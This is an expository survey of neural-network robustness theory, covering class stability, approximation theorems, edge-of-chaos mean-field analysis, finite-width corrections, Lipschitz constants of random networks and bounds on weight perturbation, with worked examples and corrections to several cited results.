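On the interval from $-1$ to 1, a rule that changes class at 0 has $h(x) = \min(|x|, 1 - |x|)$ and class stability 0.5. Moving the change to $-0.5$ raises the class stability to 0.625, because more points lie far from the boundary. Flipping the labels of the two points $-0.5$ and 0.5 in the original rule lowers it to 0.25, and a rule that changes class at every rational number has class stability 0. The paper's values are larger because they leave out the edge of the domain. It gives 0.5 for the rule with two flipped points, but the value should then be 0.375.

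A second version ignores exceptions that together have zero volume. It therefore gives the same score to the clean rule, the rule with two flipped points, and even the rule that changes at every rational number.

Their first theorem is that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any compact set of inputs, some network with one hidden layer predicts the correct class at every point of the set more than $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary. A deep network of fixed width can do the same. A width of $d + q + 2$ is enough for $d$ inputs and $q$ classes, or 3,084 for CIFAR-10.

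The activation function must be continuous, not a polynomial, and have a continuous, nonzero derivative around at least one point. ReLU, tanh, GELU and the other common functions that act on single units all qualify, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one of them. A step function does not qualify, and the theorem does not cover GroupSort because it acts on groups of units. Liu and Hansen note that a polynomial that is not a straight line, such as $x^2$, also works for the deep network.

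The proof defines the score for class $i$ as $h(x)$ where $i$ is the correct class and 0 elsewhere. These scores are continuous, so by a classical approximation theorem, some network differs from them by less than $\varepsilon/2$. At a point more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, the network's score for the correct class is therefore above $\varepsilon/2$, and its other scores are below $\varepsilon/2$.

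Liu and Hansen also prove that the score vector they construct has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and conclude that a network stable in the Lipschitz sense exists too. That conclusion needs an approximation theorem that controls the network's slope as well as its values, because a network can be close to a 1-Lipschitz function and still be steep. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its values by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Liu and Hansen warn that training usually does not lead to the scores in their proof, because it compares the network's scores with the labels.

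The second theorem covers the whole domain. For any measurable classifier on a compact set, some network with one hidden layer has nearly the same class stability, when stability is defined to ignore sets of zero volume. This network disagrees with the classifier only on a set of arbitrarily small volume, and it matches the classifier at any finite list of points chosen in advance, provided each is a positive distance from the boundary.

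Volume is a weak measure of error here, because nearly all possible pixel arrays look like noise. A network could satisfy the theorem and still misclassify most photographs that are not on the list.

Neither theorem shows how to find the network. Liu and Hansen acknowledge this and refer to problems for which a suitable network provably exists but no algorithm can compute one beyond a certain accuracy. On non-compact domains, different inputs may need different networks, and it is an open problem whether an algorithm can choose the right one for each input.

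Class stability is extremely hard to compute. Liu and Hansen estimate it for MNIST networks by running attacks and recording the smallest perturbation found that changes the class. This gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a margin certificate gives a lower bound, so the true distance lies between them.

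## Predicting typical behaviour in deep random networks

Mean-field theory predicts how a network typically responds to a perturbation chosen independently of its weights, whereas certificates and attacks concern the most harmful perturbation of a given size. The theory covers fully connected networks with random weights, as they have before training, and becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide. In this setting, the activation function determines how deep a network can be before it can no longer distinguish between inputs.

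### The variance map, the correlation map and the factor χ

Each layer has $N$ units. The weights and biases are independent samples from normal distributions with mean 0, with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ for the weights and $\sigma_b^2$ for the biases. Dividing by $N$ keeps the weighted sums at a similar size however wide the layer is. Below, "weight variance" means $\sigma_w^2$, not $\sigma_w^2/N$.

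Let $q_\ell$, the signal size, be the mean square of the weighted sums in layer $\ell$. Each weighted sum adds up many independent random terms, so in a very wide layer it follows a normal distribution, and the average over the units equals the expected value. With $Z$ a standard normal variable, this gives the variance map

$$q_{\ell+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,Z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2.$$

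For ReLU the expected value is $q_\ell/2$, because ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no bias, the signal size therefore stays the same from layer to layer.

Now pass two inputs through the same network and let $c_\ell$ be the correlation between their weighted sums in layer $\ell$. If both signals have settled at a fixed size $q^*$, the correlation map is

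$$c_{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^*}Z_1)\,\phi\big(\sqrt{q^*}(c_\ell Z_1 + \sqrt{1-c_\ell^2}\,Z_2)\big)\big] + \sigma_b^2\Big),$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. A correlation of 1 always stays at 1, since identical inputs remain identical.

For two inputs that are nearly identical, let $\delta_j$ be the small difference between their weighted sums at unit $j$. The activation function turns it into $\phi'(z_j)\,\delta_j$. The next layer multiplies these differences by independent random weights and adds them up, so the mean square of the result is $\sigma_w^2$ times the average of $\phi'(z_j)^2\delta_j^2$. In a wide layer the slopes and the differences average separately, and each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two inputs by

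$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z)^2\big].$$

The distance itself changes by a factor of $\sqrt\chi$, where $\chi$ is also the slope of the correlation map at $c = 1$. Mali and colleagues numerically evaluate the averages in these formulas for eight activation functions, including GELU and the sigmoid.

The product bound multiplies worst-case factors, whereas $\chi$ uses mean squares, so the two can differ by many orders of magnitude. A wide square matrix with weight variance 2 has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so 50 such layers with ReLU have a product bound of about $4 \times 10^{22}$. But their $\chi$ is 1, so they typically leave small distances unchanged.

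### Order, chaos and the depth scale

If $\chi < 1$, the network is in the ordered phase. Nearby inputs move closer together with each layer, and in the common cases any two inputs end up with correlation 1. If $\chi > 1$, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a value below 1 that is the same for every pair. The edge of chaos is the set of weight and bias variances at which $\chi = 1$. *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks* (Murray, Abrol and Tanner, 2021) interprets the ordered phase as too little sensitivity to input perturbations and the chaotic phase as too much.

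In the ordered phase, the dissimilarity $1 - c_\ell$ eventually shrinks by a factor of $\chi$ per layer. The depth scale

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln\chi}$$

is the number of layers over which it falls to $1/e$, or 37%, of its value. For $\chi = 0.9$ the depth scale is about 9.5 layers, and after 50 layers only 0.5% of a small dissimilarity remains. In the chaotic phase with $\chi = 1.1$, the squared distance between two very close inputs grows by a factor of 117 over 50 layers.

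Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, tested whether this affects training. They trained networks with 200 layers of 300 units for 100 passes through the MNIST digits. With a weight variance and bias variance of 1, which puts ReLU, tanh and ELU in the ordered phase, accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. At the edge of chaos it reached 93.6% with ReLU, 97.2% with tanh and 97.6% with ELU. ReLU fails in the ordered setting because $\chi$ is 0.5 there. After 200 layers the dissimilarity between two inputs has shrunk to about $10^{-60}$ of its original value, far below rounding error, so the last layers receive the same signal for every image.

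### Which activation functions have an edge of chaos

| Activation function | Weight and bias variance where $\chi = 1$ | Does the signal size settle? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | only (2, 0) | It stays where it starts |
| Tanh | a curve from (1, 0) through (1.76, 0.05) and (1.95, 0.09) | Yes |
| GELU | a curve, for example through (2.19, 0.067) | Only for bias variances above about 0.17 |
| SiLU | a curve | Only for bias variances above about 0.56 |
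| Sigmoid | a curve that starts at about (103, 0) | Yes |

For ReLU, the mean square slope is ½ at any signal size, so $\chi = 1$ requires a weight variance of 2. The variance map then adds $\sigma_b^2$ in every layer, so the signal grows unless the bias variance is 0. He initialisation, the usual way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks, uses these two values.

For tanh, the mean squared slope falls as the signal grows, so each signal size has its own critical weight variance and the edge is a curve. A small bias variance keeps the signal in the nearly linear part of tanh.

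GELU and SiLU are harder to place, because the signal may not stay at the size for which $\chi = 1$. Near a fixed point, the variance map multiplies small deviations in signal size by

$$\chi + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\,\phi''(z)], \qquad z = \sqrt{q^*}\,Z.$$

For tanh the second term is negative, so a signal that is too large or too small returns to $q^*$. For GELU the term is positive when $q^*$ is below 3.56, and for SiLU when $q^*$ is below 14.3. At the edge of chaos, a positive term makes the factor exceed 1, so the signal drifts away from $q^*$.

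For GELU with weight variance 2.19 and bias variance 0.067, $\chi = 1$ at $q^* = 1$. A signal that starts at 0.9 slowly falls to 0.25, where $\chi$ is 0.78 and the depth scale is 4 layers. A signal that starts at 1.1 grows without limit, eventually by about 10% per layer. Points with $\chi = 1$ are stable only at the larger bias variances in the table, where the weight variances are just below 2.

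Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2018), in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks*, recommend SiLU partly because it has an edge of chaos. They list five points as lying on it, with bias standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5 and weight standard deviations from 1.845 down to 1.485. But putting their weight variances and signal sizes into the formula for $\chi$ gives values between 0.90 and 0.97, so the points lie in the ordered phase, near the edge. SiLU also acts like ReLU on large inputs, so at these settings the variance of a large signal keeps growing, by a factor of 1.10 to 1.70 per layer.

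The sigmoid also has an edge of chaos, but only at impractically large weight variances. With weight variance 1 and no bias, $\chi$ is about 0.056, so each layer divides the squared distance between nearby inputs by about 18. Raising the weight variance increases $\chi$ less than proportionally because the sigmoid's average output is ½, not 0. With larger weights, this constant produces large weighted sums that push the units into the flat parts of the curve, so $\chi$ reaches 1 only at a weight variance of about 103.

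A tanh network rewritten with sigmoids avoids this problem. The rewriting multiplies the variance of the weights between hidden layers by only 16, and it sets each bias to cancel the constant ½, which independent random biases cannot do.

### How quickly inputs merge at the edge

Even at the edge of chaos, the correlation between any two inputs still tends to 1, though more slowly than in the ordered phase. In their 2019 paper, Hayou and colleagues prove that for ReLU

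$$1 - c_\ell \sim \frac{9\pi^2}{2\ell^2},$$

which is about 0.018 at layer 50. The formula is a limit for large $\ell$. Iterating the exact correlation map from two uncorrelated inputs gives about 0.012 at that layer.

The kink in ReLU determines this rate. Let $\varepsilon = 1 - c$. Two similar inputs fall on opposite sides of the kink at a fraction of the units proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and each of those units reduces their squared distance by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The loss per layer is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, so over many layers $\varepsilon$ decays like $1/\ell^2$.

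Without a kink, the loss comes from curvature and is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which gives the slower decay

$$1 - c_\ell \sim \frac{\beta}{\ell}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]}{q^*\,\mathbb{E}[\phi''(z)^2]}.$$

For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, $\beta$ is about 6.2, so the dissimilarity at layer 50 is about 0.12, about seven times ReLU's 0.018. The result also covers ELU, whose second derivative jumps at zero. It assumes the signal size has settled, so it does not apply to GELU or SiLU when their signal size drifts.

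A smaller bias variance makes $\beta$ larger, but it also makes the signal smaller and the network more nearly linear. Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing the bias variance so that $\beta$ roughly equals the number of layers. For tanh networks with 30 layers, this rule gives a bias standard deviation of 0.071, while the best value in a numerical search was 0.080. With 200 layers, the values were 0.022 and 0.020. Murray and colleagues instead change the activation function to a bounded one that is exactly linear up to a distance $a$ from zero. They prove that correlations converge more slowly as $\sigma_b^2/a^2$ falls, so a wider linear region permits a larger bias variance. In their experiments, the function's shape outside that region had little effect on training.

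Skip connections reduce the need for tuning. Hayou and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with skip connections and no biases, dissimilarity also shrinks at the rate $1/\ell^2$ for every positive weight variance. However, the signal grows by a factor of $1 + \sigma_w^2/2$ per layer.

### Networks of finite width

In a real layer, an average over $N$ units fluctuates around its expected value by a relative amount of about $1/\sqrt N$. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, calculates the effect on the distance between two inputs. Let $D_\ell$ be the squared distance in layer $\ell$. Then

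$$\ln D_{\ell+1} - \ln D_\ell = \ln\sigma_w^2 + \ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_j \phi'(z_j)^2\,\eta_j^2\Big),$$

where $\eta_j$ is the difference at unit $j$, scaled to have variance 1. In an infinitely wide layer every step equals $\ln\chi$. In a finite one the steps vary at random, so $\ln D_\ell$ follows a random walk.

The walk drifts downwards even if the average multiplier is 1. Suppose each layer multiplies $D$ by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. In a typical network the two factors occur equally often, and each pair of them multiplies $D$ by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After 20 layers the typical value of $D$ is about 6% of the original. The mean over many networks stays the same because a few networks have many factors of 1.5 and therefore very large values of $D$.

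Caesar finds that the drift per layer is $\ln\chi + a_1/N$ to first order in $1/N$, where $N$ is the width and $a_1$ is negative. For ReLU $a_1 = -2.5$, and for tanh with a bias variance of 0.05 it is $-1.68$. Keeping the typical distance constant therefore requires $\chi$ slightly above 1. For tanh this raises the critical weight variance by about $8/N$, or 0.12 at width 64. Simulations at that width gave an increase of 0.14, and from width 256 up they agreed with the formula within the statistical error.

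Gradients follow the same random walk backward through the network. Over 96 tanh layers of width 64, the drift at the infinite-width edge multiplies the squared gradient by $e^{-1.68 \times 96/64} \approx 0.08$. In Caesar's simulations the median squared gradient fell to 0.08 of its value at the output, compared with 0.83 at the corrected edge. This factor depends on the ratio of depth to width, so at width 1,024 the same formula gives 0.85 without any correction.

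Earlier studies disagreed about the shift, and Caesar attributes the disagreement to the difference between mean and typical values. Calculations that averaged over many networks found no shift at order $1/N$, while simulations of single networks found the transition at a larger weight variance. In Caesar's analysis, the critical point for the mean moves to a slightly smaller weight variance.

Replacing the random matrices with random rotations tests the mechanism, because a rotation preserves length and so removes one source of fluctuation. With rotations, the measured shift was about four times smaller, which is consistent with the mechanism. It was 13% to 18% below the value Caesar calculated for rotations, and the preprint does not explain the difference.

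The finite-width correction had little effect on training. Caesar trained 100 tanh networks per setting on MNIST, each with 96 layers of 64 units. Average accuracy was 71.3% with a standard rule that sets the weight variance to 1, 89.3% at a well-chosen point on the infinite-width edge, and 90.3% with the correction. The difference between the last two is within statistical error. Most of the gain came from the chosen point and a smaller first layer. To choose the point, Caesar measured how much information about the similarity of two inputs survives to the last layer, and found that this information begins to fall once the depth exceeds about $2\beta$. The rule of Hayou and colleagues stays within that limit because it sets the depth to about $\beta$.

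### Typical directions and worst directions

The factor $\chi$ applies to a perturbation chosen independently of the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can change the output far more. For example, if $f(x) = b \cdot x$ has 10,000 inputs, $b$ has length 1 and a random direction, and $x$ has length 100, then the output is roughly a standard normal number. Moving $x$ by a distance of 2, which is 2% of its length, typically changes the output by 0.02 if the direction is random. Moving it the same distance along the gradient changes the output by 2, which is enough to reverse its sign in 95% of cases.

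In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) prove that a small change to the input can also flip the sign of a random nonlinear network's output. They fix an input vector of Euclidean norm $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is its dimension, draw the weights at random, and take one step along the gradient in the direction that moves the output towards the opposite sign. As $d$ and the width grow, the probability that the output changes sign tends to 1, while the size of the step relative to the input tends to 0.

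The result for two-layer networks requires an activation function that is continuous and not constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. All common activation functions that act on single units meet these conditions, as does squared ReLU. Changing the activation function therefore does not defend a random network. A second theorem extends the result to networks with more layers.

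The proof is difficult mainly because the gradient depends on the same weights as the output. Montanari and Wu split the first weight matrix into the part that acts on $x$ and the part that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$. The slopes of the hidden units at $x$ depend only on the first part, so the second part is still random once the slopes are known. This lets them calculate the output after the step.

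Earlier theorems of this kind applied only to networks of limited width, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu's result has no such limit and also covers the infinitely wide networks for which mean-field theory is exact. A network can therefore be exactly at the edge of chaos and still have adversarial examples near almost every input.

Other theorems bound the Lipschitz constant, which takes the worst case over inputs as well as directions. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden ReLU layers, one output and weight variance 2 in the hidden layers. The output weights have variance 1. If there are no biases and the layers are wide enough, then with high probability the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is

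$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

up to a fixed numerical factor. A perturbation of length 1 chosen without regard to the weights typically changes the output of such a network by about 1. Choosing the worst direction at a typical input raises this to about $\sqrt d$, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Choosing the worst input as well adds at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which is 1.8 for 10 layers and 2.4 for 100. In a random ReLU network, then, nearly all of the gap between typical and worst-case behaviour comes from the direction of the perturbation.

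The same result shows how loose the product bound is here. With ten hidden layers, the nine weight matrices between them multiply the bound by about 11,600, but the true constant grows only with the square root of a logarithm of the depth.

The theorem requires a width of at least order $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For ten layers, $L^6$ is a million, so practical networks are too narrow unless the unknown numerical factor is tiny. With random biases, the lower bound stays the same, but the upper bound grows with the square root of the depth and, for common bias distributions, with the square root of the logarithm of the width. The group's 2023 upper and lower bounds matched only for one hidden layer, where the constant is of order $\sqrt d$. For deeper networks, the upper bound grew exponentially with depth. Dirksen and colleagues also cite a recent upper bound for smooth activation functions, but it still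 grows exponentially with depth, so ReLU cannot yet be compared as sharply with functions such as tanh or GELU.

### Testing the assumptions

The two maps assume that weighted sums follow a normal distribution. Wolinski and Arbel (2022), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, passed CIFAR-10 images through random networks of finite width and found that this assumption mostly failed. The distribution moved further from normal in deeper layers, particularly with tanh and ReLU. Theory also predicts that extreme values become more common with depth.

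The random walk can explain this departure from normality. If the weights are normally distributed, the weighted sums in a layer are exactly normal given the previous layer's values, but their variance differs from network to network. Pooling many networks therefore mixes normal distributions of different widths, which gives more extreme values than a single normal distribution. Caesar's calculation allows for the varying variance, so the departure does not undermine it.

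Wolinski and Arbel also refute the claim that the signal size can settle at no more than one nonzero value, by constructing an activation function with infinitely many such values. For an unfamiliar activation function, one should therefore iterate the variance map from the actual input size before calculating $\chi$.

The weights are independent at the start of training by design, but gradients pass back through the same matrices as the signal. Hayou and colleagues treat the forward and backward weights as independent of each other. Caesar shows that this assumption isn't needed to predict the size of a gradient that starts in a random direction at the output, because a random matrix and its transpose stretch vectors by the same random factors.

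Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the formulas no longer apply. The experiments with 96 and 200 layers show that the initial weights determine whether a deep plain network can learn, but not that $\chi$ still describes its sensitivity after training, which depends on how far the weights have moved. Caesar's calculations also leave out convolutions and skip connections, which follow different recursions.

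### The objection that "signal propagation" is ill defined

Philipp (2021) argues in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* that signal propagation is not well defined or meaningful. He adds that shifting the activations by a constant changes the correlation, and that the division into order and chaos predicts little about networks that do not behave like infinitely deep ones.

The point about shifts holds if correlation means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as it does in the correlation map. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have correlation 0. Adding 10 to every entry gives $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$, which are the same distance apart but have correlation 0.995. The point about depth is also correct. A network with $\chi = 0.9$ is in the ordered phase, but with three layers it keeps 73% of a small dissimilarity and may train well.

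The objection applies to the loose statement that a signal "propagates well", which could refer to the signal's size, the correlation between inputs, the distance between them or the gradient. It does not affect the theorems, because $q$, $c$ and $\chi$ have exact definitions. The dispute over finite width arose partly because some researchers studied the mean distance and others the typical one. To check a claim about propagation, a reader needs to know the quantity, the depth and the width, and whether the claim concerns an average over networks or a typical network.

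Philipp's alternative is a single number that anyone can compute for any network with one input and one output layer, the nonlinearity coefficient. For a function of one variable whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[f'(x)^2]}{\operatorname{Var} f(x)}},$$

the root-mean-square slope divided by the standard deviation of the output. With normally distributed inputs, it is 1 for every straight line that is not flat, 1.66 for $|x|$ and about 5 for $\sin(5x)$. Shifting or rescaling the output leaves it unchanged, which is not true of the Lipschitz constant. Philipp reports that its value before training is a powerful predictor of a network's test error after training. As an average over inputs, however, it cannot replace a worst-case bound.

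## Bounding the effect of changed weights and continued training

The certificates so far assume fixed weights, and mean-field theory averages over random ones. But engineers often change a network's weights after testing it, by rounding them to save memory, setting some to zero (pruning), or continuing training. A bound for such changes resembles the product bound, except that each layer also adds new error to the error it passes on.

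### Rounding error, layer by layer

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive such a bound for ReLU networks with $L$ layers and no biases. Let $U^{(\ell)}$ be the change to the matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, and let $z^{(\ell)}$ and $\tilde z^{(\ell)}$ be the weighted sums before and after the change. Then

$$\tilde z^{(\ell)} - z^{(\ell)} = \big(W^{(\ell)} + U^{(\ell)}\big)\big(\phi(\tilde z^{(\ell-1)}) - \phi(z^{(\ell-1)})\big) + U^{(\ell)}\phi(z^{(\ell-1)}).$$

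The two terms on the right need different assumptions about the activation function.

- The first term is the error from earlier layers. If $\phi$ has slopes of at most 1, it does not enlarge this error.
- The second term is the new error, which grows with the hidden values $\phi(z^{(\ell-1)})$. If $\phi(0) = 0$ as well, then $\|\phi(z)\| \le \|z\|$, so the hidden values have length at most $\|x\|$ times the product of the earlier spectral norms.

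Write $\varepsilon_\ell = \|U^{(\ell)}\|_2/\|W^{(\ell)}\|_2$ for the relative error in layer $\ell$, and $\Delta_\ell$ for the length of the difference on the left. Combining the two estimates gives

$$\Delta_\ell \le (1+\varepsilon_\ell)\,\|W^{(\ell)}\|_2\,\Delta_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon_\ell\,\|x\|\prod_{k\le \ell}\|W^{(k)}\|_2.$$

Neyshabur and colleagues assume that no $\varepsilon_\ell$ exceeds $1/L$. By induction, the output then changes by at most

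$$e\,\|x\|\,\prod_{\ell}\|W^{(\ell)}\|_2\,\sum_\ell \varepsilon_\ell,$$

where $e \approx 2.72$ is an upper limit for $(1+1/L)^L$.

Suppose each of ten layers has spectral norm 1.5 and rounding changes each matrix by 0.5%. The norms multiply to 57.7 and the relative errors add up to 0.05. Multiplying these two numbers by the perturbation bound's factor of e shows that the output changes by at most 7.8 times the length of the input. The product bound limits the output itself to 58 times the length of the input, so the rounding error is at most 14% of that limit, but the actual output may be far smaller. If an input of length 1 produces an output of length 5, the bound of 7.8 doesn't rule out rounding changing the output completely.

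Solving the recursion exactly replaces the factor $e\sum_\ell\varepsilon_\ell$ with $\prod_\ell(1+\varepsilon_\ell) - 1$, which lowers the bound from 7.8 to 2.9 and removes the condition that $\varepsilon_\ell \le 1/L$. No smaller bound can follow from the norms and relative errors alone, because a chain of ten single ReLU units with weight 1.5 attains this one when every weight rises by 0.5%. For an input of length 1, the predicted class does not change if its margin exceeds $\sqrt2$ times the bound, or 4.2.

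An error of 0.5% corresponds to roughly nine bits per weight. For a large matrix of independent normal weights, rounding each weight to one of 512 evenly spaced values within four standard deviations of zero changes the matrix by about 0.45% in spectral norm.

### When the activation function is not zero at zero

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* states the result for every activation function with slopes of at most 1 and $\phi(0) = 0$.

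This 2018 version covers leaky ReLU, tanh, ELU and the absolute value. GELU and SiLU are zero at zero, but their slopes can exceed 1. With GELU, each layer can enlarge earlier errors by a further factor of 1.129, which raises the bound in the ten-layer example from 2.9 to 5.4.

The result is false for the sigmoid. It implies that the output at $x = 0$ cannot change, but a sigmoid unit returns ½ for zero input, so changing the second weight matrix can alter the output. A correct bound can use the fact that sigmoid values lie between 0 and 1, so the vector of $N$ unit values has length at most $\sqrt N$. Each layer then adds an error of at most $\|U^{(\ell)}\|_2\sqrt N$, and the sigmoid, whose slope is at most ¼, reduces earlier errors by a factor of at least 4.

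With 100 units per layer and the same norms and rounding errors as before, each layer multiplies the earlier error by at most 0.38 and adds at most 0.075. The bound on the total error levels off at about 0.12, almost regardless of the input. Moving the input by a distance of 1 changes this network's output by at most 0.00022, so the bound allows rounding to shift the output about 500 times as far as that move can.

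Biases cause a similar problem in ReLU networks. Fixed biases cancel in the difference, but they can still make the hidden values larger than the product of the norms, so the second term needs a separate bound on those values.

### Change relative to the output

An error of 2.9 matters more for a small output than for a large one. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, therefore bound the change as a fraction of the output. Their theorem needs a lower limit on the activation function as well as an upper one. For some $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$, and all vectors $u$ and $v$,

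$$\alpha\|u\| \le \|\phi(u)\| \le \beta\|u\|, \qquad \alpha\|u-v\| \le \|\phi(u)-\phi(v)\| \le \beta\|u-v\|.$$

In addition, the old matrices, the new matrices and the changes between them must all have a condition number of at most $\kappa$. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The relative change in the output is then at most

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\kappa^2\Big)^{L}\Big[\prod_{\ell}\Big(1+\frac{\|U^{(\ell)}\|_F}{\|W^{(\ell)}\|_F}\Big)-1\Big],$$

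where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The lower limit keeps the output from reaching zero, where the relative error would have no bound. ReLU has no such limit because it turns every vector of negative numbers into zero. Tanh doesn't satisfy the limit because its output stays below 1 however large the input is, and the absolute value doesn't because it maps $u$ and $-u$ to the same vector. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not technically cover ReLU and give leaky ReLU as an example that it does cover.

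The bound is very large even for leaky ReLU. With a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, $\beta/\alpha$ is 100, so in a ten-layer network with relative changes of 0.5%, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{18}$ in the best case, $\kappa = 1$.

The theorem also holds only if the condition number of a matrix with fewer rows than columns counts as infinite, because such a matrix sends some nonzero vectors to zero. For example, suppose the weights of a single leaky ReLU unit change from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.01)$. At the input $(0.001, 1)$, the output rises from 0.001 to 0.011, a relative change of 10, but the formula with $\kappa = 1$ allows at most 1. Counting the condition number as infinite rules out the last layer of most classifiers, which has fewer outputs than inputs.

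For practical use, Bernstein and colleagues drop the large factor in front and make the modelling assumption that the loss gradient changes by no more than the expression in square brackets. Under this assumption, a step along the negative gradient lowers the loss if the relative change in each layer is less than $2^{1/L} - 1$, which is 41% for two layers and 4.4% for 16.

Their experiment supports the dependence on depth. They trained networks with 2 and 16 layers on MNIST, froze them at ten points during training, and moved all the weights along the gradient by increasing relative amounts. The loss and the change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the step in the 16-layer network, but much more mildly in the 2-layer network.

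### Margins when every weight can move

Rounding weights to a fixed grid limits how far each one moves. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses this limit to bound the gap between two scores directly. It assumes a nondecreasing, nonnegative activation function with slopes of at most 1, such as ReLU or the sigmoid.

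Suppose that each weight in layer $k$ moves by at most $\varepsilon_k$. Every weighted sum in that layer then changes by at most $\varepsilon_k S_{k-1}$, where $S_{k-1}$ is the sum of the absolute values that the layer receives. Each later layer $m$ multiplies the largest error by at most $R_m$, its largest row sum of absolute weights. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the last matrix that produce scores $i$ and $j$, the gap between those scores changes by at most

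$$\sum_{k<L}\varepsilon_k\,S_{k-1}\,R_{k+1}\cdots R_{L-1}\,\|w_i-w_j\|_1 + 2\,\varepsilon_L\,S_{L-1}.$$

The original network gives the correct value of $S_{k-1}$ when only one layer changes, but when several change, the formula needs the largest value $S_{k-1}$ can take in the perturbed network. Tsai and colleagues estimate this value by raising every weight after the first layer as far as the limits allow. In the first layer, they raise the weights on positive inputs and lower the weights on negative ones.

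This estimate can be too low, because a larger hidden value lowers the next weighted sum when its weight is negative. The multi-layer theorem is therefore false as stated. In one counterexample, a small ReLU network has input 1, a first layer of two units with weight 1, and a second layer of one unit with weights 10 and $-10$. The second-layer unit outputs 0, so the two scores, which have weights 1 and 0, are also 0. If every weight can change by 0.1, the first-layer weights can become 1.1 and 0.9, the second-layer weights 10.1 and $-9.9$, and the score weights 1.1 and $-0.1$. The gap between the scores is then 2.64, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 2.26.

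Bound propagation corrects the estimate if its intervals also account for the changes in the weights. In the example, the second layer's output can reach 2.2, not 0.22 as originally estimated, and the bound rises to 2.66.

The experiments in the same paper do not depend on the theorem. Tsai and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on MNIST with a loss that penalises both the estimated change in the margin and large weights. They then attacked the weights with 200 gradient steps. Averaged over a range of attack strengths, the best network was about twice as accurate as one with standard training. When they rounded the weights to two bits, its accuracy fell a third as much as the standard network's.

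### Rescaling ReLU units

A bound based on the distance between weights can be large even when two networks compute the same function. For example, suppose a ReLU unit is rescaled so that its incoming and outgoing weights go from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1. The relative changes are 9 and 0.9, so the exact form of the layerwise bound on the output change is 18 times the input, although the output doesn't change. Leaky ReLU and absolute-value units can also be rescaled this way without changing the function, but tanh and GELU units cannot.

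Neyshabur and colleagues partly avoid the problem. From their perturbation bound they derive an upper limit on the error rate on new data, and this limit stays the same when all of one layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and another's are divided by 10. Rescaling a single unit can still change the limit, because the resulting changes in the spectral norms do not cancel.

Rescaling can also change the effect of rounding. Rounding to multiples of 0.5 leaves the weights 1 and 1 unchanged, but if they are first rescaled to 10 and 0.1, they round to 10 and 0, which switches the unit off. A bound for rounding should therefore depend on how the weights are scaled, although a bound on the distance between two given functions should not.

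Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, achieve this by comparing paths. For each path from an input to an output, they multiply the weights along it. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on the path by 10 and divides the next by 10, so the product stays the same. In a network with biases, paths can also start at hidden units. Let $\Phi(\theta)$ be the list of all these products for a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. If no weight changes sign between $\theta$ and $\theta'$, then

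$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1 \le \max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)\,\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1.$$

The sign condition is necessary. A ReLU unit has the path product 1 whether its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 or both $-1$, but it computes $\max(0,x)$ in the first case and $\min(0,x)$ in the second.

In the small network from the beginning, the nonzero path products are 2, 2, 1 and $-1$, and their absolute values add up to 6. Shrinking every weight by 1% shrinks each product by 1.99%, so the path distance is 0.119. At the input $(2,1)$ the bound is twice that, 0.24, and the scores change by 0.14 in total. Rescaling the hidden units before comparing the two networks leaves both the bound and the change in the scores the same.

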